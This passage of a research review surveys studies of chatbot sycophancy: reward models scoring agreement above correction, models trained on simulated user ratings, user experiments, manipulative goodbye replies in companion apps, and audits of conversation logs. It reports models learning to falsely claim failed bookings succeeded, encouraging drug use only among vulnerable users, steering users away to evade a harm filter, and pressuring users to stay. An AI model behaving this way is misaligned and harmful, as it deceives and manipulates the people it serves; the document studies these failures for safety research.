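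### When truth and agreement conflict

Sharma and colleagues tested the conflict with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared a truthful answer with a sycophantic one that argued convincingly that the user was right. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time when the truthful answer only said that the user was wrong.

When the truthful answer also explained why the misconception was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher than the sycophantic answer. But on the hardest misconceptions, it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

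Sharma and colleagues had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 drafts, which made the test harder because these answers were far more persuasive than most. But the crowd workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, which made it easier because they had no pride at stake. They also couldn't look anything up, much like a user who trusts the chatbot.

Users seem much more likely to accept an unwelcome answer when it is explained. The candle seller might dislike being told that her plan won't work but accept it once she sees that she keeps only $2 a box. Approval and usefulness conflict less when the useful answer is well written, and training on approval can teach a model to write that way.

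Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score answers that endorse a user's mistake above answers that correct it. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a mistaken guess at the answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score.

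They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, as Chai did with its drafts. On questions where the reward model scored agreement higher than correction, sycophancy rose with the number of answers. The same procedure reduced sycophancy on the other questions, which were the majority, so an average over all of them could have hidden the increase.

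Results for fully trained models are mixed. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than a corresponding model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues tracked sycophancy during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2. The model became more inclined to praise texts that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem.

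But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to choose among up to 32 drafts from an older Claude model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. The older model was also less easily swayed by users' guesses. The researchers found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning, so earlier training had probably contributed.

### Training on simulated users

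None of these studies trained a model on users' ratings alone, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did so with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the changed model, and repeated the process.

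In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and gave a thumbs-up if it supported them. Within a few rounds the model learned to encourage them. In another setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, because users rated it badly when it admitted the error.

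A model might be expected to encourage drug use if every user rewards it for doing so. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the therapy users reward good advice and only 2% reward encouragement. The model learned to use the users' descriptions to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged drug use only among the 2%, giving the others appropriate advice. The descriptions of the vulnerable users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to single them out when the researchers omitted these hints.

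This model would probably do well in an A/B test. Its answers would be fine for 98% of users, and the other 2% would rate it more highly than before, so the average rating would rise. Offline evaluations might also miss the problem. The therapy model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse on Sharma and colleagues' published sycophancy tests than it had before its training.

The experiment shows what a model can learn if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do. The simulated users followed instructions, and training rewarded the model only for their ratings. A company that also rewarded accuracy and safety would make harmful answers less likely. Williams and colleagues saw similar results with larger models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still much smaller than the leading commercial models.

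*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports a similar result for models that compete for audiences. In its experiments, models learned from the reactions of simulated customers, voters and social media users, and gains in performance consistently came with more harmful behaviour. Because the audiences were simulated, the study shares the main weakness of the work by Williams and colleagues.

A model can treat users differently only if it knows something about them, as chatbots with a memory do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user just before that user's message. The rate of inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The models had no extra training for this test and no instructions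 to please the user.

### Friendlier answers and more errors

People may reward a friendly tone without wanting false answers. Han and colleagues found that training Meta's assistant on users' heart reactions made it more cheerful, but they didn't test whether it also gave in more often to users' mistakes.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of tone on accuracy. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers by supervised fine-tuning. The training used no user ratings, so the experiment separates the effect of a warmer tone from the effect of training on approval.

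The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' across questions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, all above the 7.4-point average.

Training on any new set of answers might have made the models worse, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on such tests could miss their loss of accuracy.

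Models seem to learn warmth and sycophancy together, although the candle example showed that the two are different. One reason may be that in human writing, people who are being kind often avoid contradicting each other. Another may be that GPT-4o softened some corrections when it rewrote the answers. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 rewritten answers with the originals, which would catch frequent changes of meaning but could easily miss rare ones.

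This suggests that training on approval could lead to errors indirectly, because users reward a warm tone, training makes the model warmer, and the warmer model corrects people less. Each step has some support, but no study has followed a single model through all three. In Meta's live test, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People are likely to talk about their feelings in such conversations, and the warm models lost the most accuracy when users expressed sadness.

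### What users' reactions can teach

Companies can also learn about real failures from users' reactions. A programmer may reply that the code crashes, and someone who asked for three sentences may complain about getting ten. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. The conversations contained no ratings, so the models had to learn from how users replied to each answer. They improved on all four benchmarks in the study, including a test of following instructions and one of knowledge and reasoning.

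*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that learning from users' written feedback improved performance on reasoning and other tasks. *WildReward* (2026) used 186,000 pieces of feedback extracted from WildChat to train a reward model, which it then used to improve a chatbot. A company that ignored users' reactions to keep its chatbot from flattering them would lose this information.

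These gains don't rule out sycophancy, because the benchmarks in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* cover general ability and none of them tests whether a model gives in to a user's false belief. A model could become better at following instructions and more sycophantic at the same time.

Written replies can also mislead a model. When Sharma and colleagues answered chatbots with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", an early version of Claude wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If training treats every objection as evidence of a bad answer, the model may learn to back down from correct answers. The training method would have to distinguish a report that the code crashes from a complaint that the answer was unwelcome.

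Han and colleagues found that hearts on Meta's assistant tended to go with helpfulness, which suggests that people often like good answers. Users who gave hearts to more of the answers on their first day were also more likely to be active in the second week, even after the researchers accounted for how much they used the assistant that day.

But people gave hearts to factual answers that they *thought* were correct, which may be why the reward model trained on hearts was poor at recognising false answers. The model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because people seldom react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request. Han and colleagues tried removing such cases from the training data, with little success, and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

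### Correcting the reward

A company can keep the approval signal and subtract a penalty when a model agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the notation used above, it is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the mixed-reward example, agreeing earns 0.2 more than correcting, so the penalty is 0.2. This cancels the advantage and leaves the model agreeing with the false claim 30% of the time, as it did at the start. The company would need a penalty of 1.2 to get back to the 14% achieved with the primary signal alone.

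Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty mathematically but didn't train a model with it. They point out that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting a similar penalty when choosing among drafts. To use the penalty, the company must be able to detect agreement and know which claims are false. This is feasible for prompts with known answers, but for the candle plan, somebody would have to do the arithmetic first. A model may also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

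Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler correction. They added a user request for truthful answers to each conversation before the reward model scored it. When these scores were used to select from a set of drafts, the selected answers were consistently less sycophantic. The reward model could evidently identify answers that were more truthful than the ones it normally scored highest.

The reward model still made many mistakes on hard questions. For the most difficult misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 drafts. The unmodified reward model picked a sycophantic draft about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred a truthful draft if there was one. So in about half the cases, the reward model picked a sycophantic draft even though a truthful one was available.

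Williams and colleagues used another language model to filter out training conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, but this helped only partly. In the booking experiment, the chatbot stopped lying about its bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. This also let it avoid admitting the error, and the filter was less likely to catch this behavior. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, did little to stop the chatbot therapist from encouraging harm, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests.

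Developers can also replace users with an AI judge, so that the score need not depend on whether someone enjoyed the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that this can cause sycophancy too. They asked Claude Opus to write scoring instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, and for the opposite of each. They then trained copies of a small Llama model using a judge that followed one set of instructions or the other.

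After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the desirable qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The difference between the first two groups had grown from 0.3 points after ten steps to 3 points, and was still growing. It was still small, though, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had deliberately picked qualities likely to produce it. With 20 qualities chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

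Some of the instructions show how the problem arises. Claude's instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although its request didn't mention sycophancy.

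## Experiments on how people respond to sycophantic answers

Training or selecting a chatbot by users' approval makes it more sycophantic only if users approve of sycophantic answers. Several research groups have tested whether they do by randomly assigning people to chatbots that take their side or don't. The researchers have also studied whether people come back to a sycophantic chatbot and whether it leaves them worse off, but the evidence on both questions is much weaker than the evidence on preference.

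### How often chatbots take the user's side

Most earlier tests of sycophancy checked whether a model repeats a user's factual mistake. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, looked at whether a model endorses what the user has done or plans to do. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, as when it answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you", which the user may have been hoping to hear.

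Cheng and colleagues gave three sets of prompts to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four other developers. To score the answers, they calculated

$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{answers that endorse the action}}{\text{answers that endorse it} + \text{answers that don't}}.$$

On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that the models did so 48% more. This probably means 48 percentage points, because they label each model with its difference from the human rate. That would put the models at about 87%, while a relative increase of 48% would put them at 58%. On statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models' endorsement rate was 47%.

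The rate leaves out the majority of answers, which took no clear side. On the requests for advice, a typical model took a clear side only 885 times. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also counted the unclear answers in other ways, and say in the preprint of the same paper that the models still endorsed actions much more often than humans did. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

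The remaining prompts were 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and others judge who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. This figure is harder to interpret because a model answering at random would also side with the poster half the time. Testing posts where the poster was judged to be in the right would show whether the models favour the user or just judge disputes badly. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* mentions separate research in which changing the pronouns or tone of such posts could flip a model's advice.

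### Apologies and feeling in the right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's reply had supported the poster. Participants read either that reply or a critical one that agreed with the forum users. In the third experiment, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a sycophantic or a critical version of GPT-4o.

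Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. They also rated the answer's quality and how likely they were to use the chatbot again for similar questions. The table gives the estimated difference between the sycophantic and critical versions, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair | Quality of the answer | Likely to return |
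|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying tone (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, varying stated source (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own dispute, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgement were smallest when people discussed their own disputes, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about them. Participants who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic reply. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although nobody received the messages.

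These differences come from comparing sycophantic answers with critical ones, so they don't measure the effect of sycophancy alone. According to the preprint, the sycophantic chatbot in the live chat had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the critical one to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may therefore come from people feeling less in the right after the critical chatbot condemned their actions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, explaining that people often took "neutral" answers as approval.

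Another weakness of the live chat is that the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody established who had been in the wrong. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case being less willing to apologise wasn't a worse outcome.

A later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral chatbot, using a second model to remove validating language from its answers. In one test, 1,099 people considered a conflict with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. A single conversation with the sycophantic version didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but this result is a reason to suspect that criticism caused part of the difference they found.

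Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of replies while keeping their content the same, and found that tone made no significant difference to people's judgements. "So it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions," Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026). Because the content didn't change, this result is consistent with the finding that warmer models made more errors.

Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human also made no significant difference to their judgements. They trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but the replies influenced them just as much. Labelling replies as "written by AI" therefore seems unlikely to protect users from flattery.

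Sycophantic answers can affect political opinions too. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more overconfident. PsyPost reports that the chatbots also inflated people's belief that they were better than average, and that people enjoyed the conversations because they felt validated. The paper was still a preprint when PsyPost described it.

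Ibrahim and colleagues found less of this kind of self-inflation when they compared sycophantic answers with neutral ones over three weeks. People who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person. They showed a slight tendency to rate themselves above people they knew, but it could have been due to chance.

### Which answers people prefer

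Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic answers about 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. People naturally prefer approval to condemnation, so the comparison with a neutral chatbot is again more informative.

Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, against 33.3% expected by chance. The other two got about 25% and 20%, calculated from the reported test statistic.

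This resembles the side-by-side choices that companies collect from users. If people chose between any two of the chatbots in the same proportions, they would pick the sycophantic one over the more popular of the other two about 69% of the time. That is a lead of about 0.8 points under the formula for reward models given earlier. In the example of a user's false claim, a lead of 0.2 was enough to make training increase agreement. However, a company's candidates would differ much less than these three chatbots, and most conversations aren't about personal dilemmas.

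People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it had understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice. In another experiment, 391 people discussed a problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support and recognition of their strengths, but not significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives.

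Users can therefore sometimes tell a pleasant answer from an informative one if asked about each quality separately, but a thumbs-up combines the two. Their judgement of usefulness isn't always reliable either. In the three-week trial, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated their conversations as more helpful and expressed a stronger intention to follow its advice.

### Intending to return and returning

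Cheng and colleagues measured only what people said they would do, though they write in their abstract that sycophancy "drives engagement". In the live chat, the rated likelihood of returning was 13% higher for the sycophantic chatbot than for the critical one. Participants gave these ratings just after a short, paid task, and nobody checked whether any of them used such a chatbot again.

People who intend to return may forget, find another chatbot or have no more disputes to discuss, while others may return out of habit without having intended to. Even if intentions predicted returns well, the size of the effect on returns would be unknown, because a rise of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale can't be converted into a percentage of users.

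Longer experiments haven't shown whether sycophancy affects retention either. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. They scheduled most participants for twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and paid a $10 bonus for completing all twelve. The rest were a control group and had no conversations. About 16% of the people assigned a chatbot dropped out, with no significant difference between versions. But this is weak evidence about retention, because the bonus gave people a reason to continue with a chatbot they disliked.

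People in the trial preferred to turn to close friends and family for advice over their assigned chatbot, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, for the sycophantic chatbot than for the neutral one. The difference emerged early and lasted all three weeks.

OpenAI's A/B test of HH remains the most direct evidence on whether users actually come back, but HH may have differed from the other candidates in more than its sycophancy. An experiment that varied only sycophancy and let people choose when to use the chatbot would show how much sycophancy contributes to return visits.

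### Whether the appeal lasts

A few weeks of using a chatbot can change what people like. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied chatbots that try to form a relationship by joking, claiming to have feelings and experiences, and showing interest in the user. This differs from sycophancy, since a chatbot can behave like a friend and still disagree, but companies may reward both for the same reason.

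The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, adjusted Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it. They made five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

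In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the others rose by 0.19, so the gap narrowed by 0.36 points each session. At that rate, it would have disappeared after roughly twelve more sessions, but the trial ended too early to show whether it did.

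People didn't find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful at any stage. So a company that compared a friendly version with a cold one by first impressions would overestimate how much people would like the friendly one a month later, and would learn nothing about its helpfulness. Kirk and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the short-term preferences that developers use in training.

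Attachment persisted as enjoyment faded. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended. Their sadness averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it increased over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "liking" and "wanting", in which people enjoy something less but still want it. The increase could also partly reflect ordinary sadness about a final goodbye.

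Conversation topics had a similar effect. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or politics. Over the month, people who discussed emotional matters rated the conversations 4.3 points less helpful than those who discussed politics, but scored 8.6 points higher on reliance. Reliance meant wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions or acting on what it had said. Judging by the users' own ratings, a company that treated reliance as proof of usefulness would have been wrong about these conversations.

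### Staying without enjoying it

Chatbots that try to stop people leaving provide the clearest evidence that engagement can rise without satisfaction. Measuring conversation length can reward a chatbot for begging people to stay, which isn't sycophancy and is almost the opposite of telling them what they want to hear.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked how often companion apps send manipulative replies when users say goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with a chatbot and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps and counted replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure, or ignored the goodbye.

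PolyBuzz used such tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average for these five apps is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used them, and including it would lower the average to about 31%. GPT-4o wrote the messages leading up to the goodbyes, although the abstract calls the goodbyes "real". De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025) that the number was much larger than any of the researchers had expected.

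Chai had earlier described using reward models to lengthen conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. Selecting answers for engagement therefore doesn't have to produce replies that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye, although Chai may have changed its methods since. De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell whether the tactics came from training, developers' instructions or something else.

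The tactics matter only if users say goodbye before they leave. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of the logged conversations they examined, depending on the chatbot. People were more likely to say goodbye in longer conversations, so the tactics would mostly reach an app's most engaged users.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and people could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. A separate group of 1,137 people only read a goodbye and one of the replies, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table shows the averages from both experiments. The neutral reply had slightly different wording in each.

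| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something it still wants to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

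All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did. The increase in engagement of up to 14 times reported in the abstract refers to the number of messages, and it looks large because people sent so few after a neutral farewell. The most effective tactic added about 82 seconds to the time people stayed.

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt after the chatbot's reply, then used a statistical model to estimate which feelings explained the extra engagement. Curiosity explained it when the chatbot hinted at something unsaid. Anger explained part of the increase in messages, probably because people wrote back to object. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra engagement. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, because the researchers couldn't assign people to feel curious or angry.

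Another experiment gives stronger evidence. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 1,160 people to get either the hint or a neutral farewell. After a 15-minute conversation, those who got the hint rated their curiosity at 68 out of 100, compared with 52 for the others. Enjoyment was almost the same, at 57 and 58. The results were similar after a five-minute conversation.

De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to one of the tactics. In about three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were simply being polite. An engagement dashboard would count each of these replies as another message.

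The hint didn't increase people's intention to quit, even though they recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that tested all six replies would therefore find that the hint kept people longest, with no obvious downside. The hint closely resembles the teaser-style phrasing that OpenAI removed from one of its models. The more aggressive replies did make people say they would quit, so a company that measured retention as well as conversation length might reject those replies but keep the hint.

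### Whether people end up worse off

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues gives the best evidence so far on lasting harm from sycophancy. The researchers chose risky topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreeing with the user could do some damage. Participants came to feel slightly more understood by both the neutral and the sycophantic chatbot during the trial, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one.

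People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If satisfaction is normally distributed, a random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had the same effect. The researchers had planned to examine this outcome but classed it as exploratory.

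Most other outcomes didn't change. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group, felt about as understood by them and showed as much intellectual humility (willingness to accept that one may be wrong). Emotional well-being didn't differ between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects could matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. That is true if the effects persist, but three weeks is too short to know whether they would grow, level off or fade.

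In one of the shorter experiments, people who had discussed a problem with a sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand it. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough. These responses might affect relationships, but the experiment did not track whether people later discussed the problem with the friend, partner or relative.

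Kirk and colleagues found that using the study's chatbots for four weeks had no discernible benefit for psychological and social health. This weakens the argument that people's growing attachment to a chatbot shows it is good for them, though it isn't evidence of harm.

In the month-long study by OpenAI and MIT, researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the link between heavy use and worse outcomes is only a correlation. The researchers also didn't compare sycophantic with non-sycophantic answers. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the study as consistent with their own finding that well-being didn't differ between chatbots.

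Surveys can follow people for longer but have the same problem establishing cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.ai and contacted them again about a year later, a much longer period than any experiment described here covered. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being through less human interaction. But people weren't randomly assigned to have an AI companion, and only 439 answered the second survey. The analysis corrects statistically for those who didn't return, but this can't fully replace their missing answers.

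### When flattery fails and when validation helps

People don't always like the most agreeable chatbot. In the test by Ibrahim and colleagues, 45% chose the neutral or challenging version. Kirk and colleagues found that moderately relationship-seeking versions appealed to people most, while stronger versions put some of them off. A company that kept making its chatbot friendlier would eventually see its ratings fall. If flattery works the same way, a company using A/B tests could reject extremely sycophantic versions and still choose a moderately sycophantic one.

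Users may also trust a chatbot less once they notice that it is flattering them. De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics people saw as most manipulative tended to make them want to quit. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences might change if sycophancy became visible, just as people lose faith in a friend when they learn that the friend's praise is insincere. They didn't test this, and their participants often missed the sycophancy, describing the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. Rathje and colleagues also describe people's "blindness to sycophantic AI".

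Validation can also help people. Someone who has been treated badly, for example, may need to hear that they did nothing wrong. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, mentions that people in mental health contexts find kind, validating conversations positive, but it also warns that feeling understood can make someone more willing to accept false beliefs. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that AI companions can reduce loneliness, mainly because people feel heard.

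A chatbot could in principle make people feel understood without endorsing everything they do. Cheng and colleagues came closest to testing this when they rewrote critical replies in the tone of a close friend. The friendlier tone didn't significantly change how people rated the replies' quality or whether they said they would return. But the rewriting mostly made the replies more casual and intimate. A chatbot might do better if it showed that it understood the user's side of the dispute before disagreeing.

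## What conversation logs and audits of deployed chatbots show

In the experiments on users, researchers chose the chatbot and usually the topic, and no trial lasted longer than about a month. Conversation logs show what people discuss with a chatbot when nobody is steering them, sometimes over years. But because these people chose their own topics and hours, logs are much worse than experiments at showing cause and effect. In an audit, researchers send prepared messages to a released chatbot, which gives them some control but doesn't show how real users behave.

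### Logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey that the researchers advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred a few. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the study can't measure how often chatbot users become delusional.

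The logs contain 391,562 messages, but two participants account for 48% of them, and five participants supplied only one conversation each. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

Moore and colleagues wrote 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient", and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score how well each code fitted each message. They compared 560 of the resulting labels with the majority view of three human raters. When Gemini had applied a label, the raters agreed only 61% of the time. They confirmed 11 of 12 chatbot messages labelled as romantic, but only 4 of 13 labelled as giving the user "grand significance". Gemini applied that second label to over a third of chatbot messages, so the true share could be far lower.

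The paper reports in one place that more than 70% of chatbot messages had some marker of sycophancy, and in another that more than 80% did. One of these markers is restating what the user said, which an honest answer may also do. The researchers didn't check ordinary users' logs for the same markers, so it is unclear whether 70% is unusually high.

Some findings don't need a comparison group, because even one chatbot reply that encourages or enables self-harm is a serious failure. In Moore and colleagues' study, two of the researchers read every message that Gemini had labelled as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%.

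### Romantic messages and long conversations

The study's most striking result about engagement is that after a romantic message, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. The researchers estimated this with a regression:

$$\log R_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_t + \beta_2 f_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $R_t$ is the number of messages left in the conversation after message $t$, $C_t$ is 1 if the message is romantic and 0 if it isn't, and $f_t$ is the fraction of the conversation already over. The remaining conversation is $e^{\beta_1}$ times as long after a romantic message as after a non-romantic one.

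It is tempting to conclude that affection keeps people talking, but the regression can't show that, partly because of how it measures position. In a conversation of $T$ messages, the number left at fraction $f$ is

$$R = T(1-f).$$

Two messages at the same fraction of the way through their conversations can therefore have different numbers of messages after them only if the conversations differ in total length. The regression shows that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations. The result would be the same if people became romantic only after they had been talking for hours.

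Suppose a man's romantic role-plays with a chatbot run to 200 messages, all affectionate, and his conversations about cooking run to 100 messages, none affectionate. Halfway through, a role-play has 100 messages left and a cooking conversation has 50, so the regression gives a ratio of two. It would give the same ratio even if he would have role-played for just as long with a less affectionate chatbot.

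Differences between people could produce the same pattern. A lonely person may both write more love messages and talk for longer, and the regression doesn't control for who is talking. Its margins of error account for the similarity of messages from the same person, but this doesn't change the estimate. Long conversations also carry more weight because every message counts separately. The longest conversation contributes 5,067 messages, while the median contributes 14.

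Moore and colleagues write in their abstract that romantic messages and claims of sentience could either promote heavy use or result from it, but in their conclusion they claim that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations". To show that these themes lengthen conversations, researchers would have to vary a chatbot's affection at random, as De Freitas and colleagues did with a chatbot's replies to goodbyes.

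### How common such conversations are on Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of 1.5 million ordinary consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, gives a better idea of how rare severe cases are. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

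The potential for false beliefs, which the researchers call reality distortion, is the closest to sycophancy. It ranges from mild, where Claude flatters the user or lets a small factual error pass, to severe, where it confirms a delusion or gives the user made-up information.

One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest. The stronger model rated 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential for reality distortion. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations.

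The risk of disempowerment depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all conversations would therefore be a poor estimate of the risk for people who ask Claude about their marriages.

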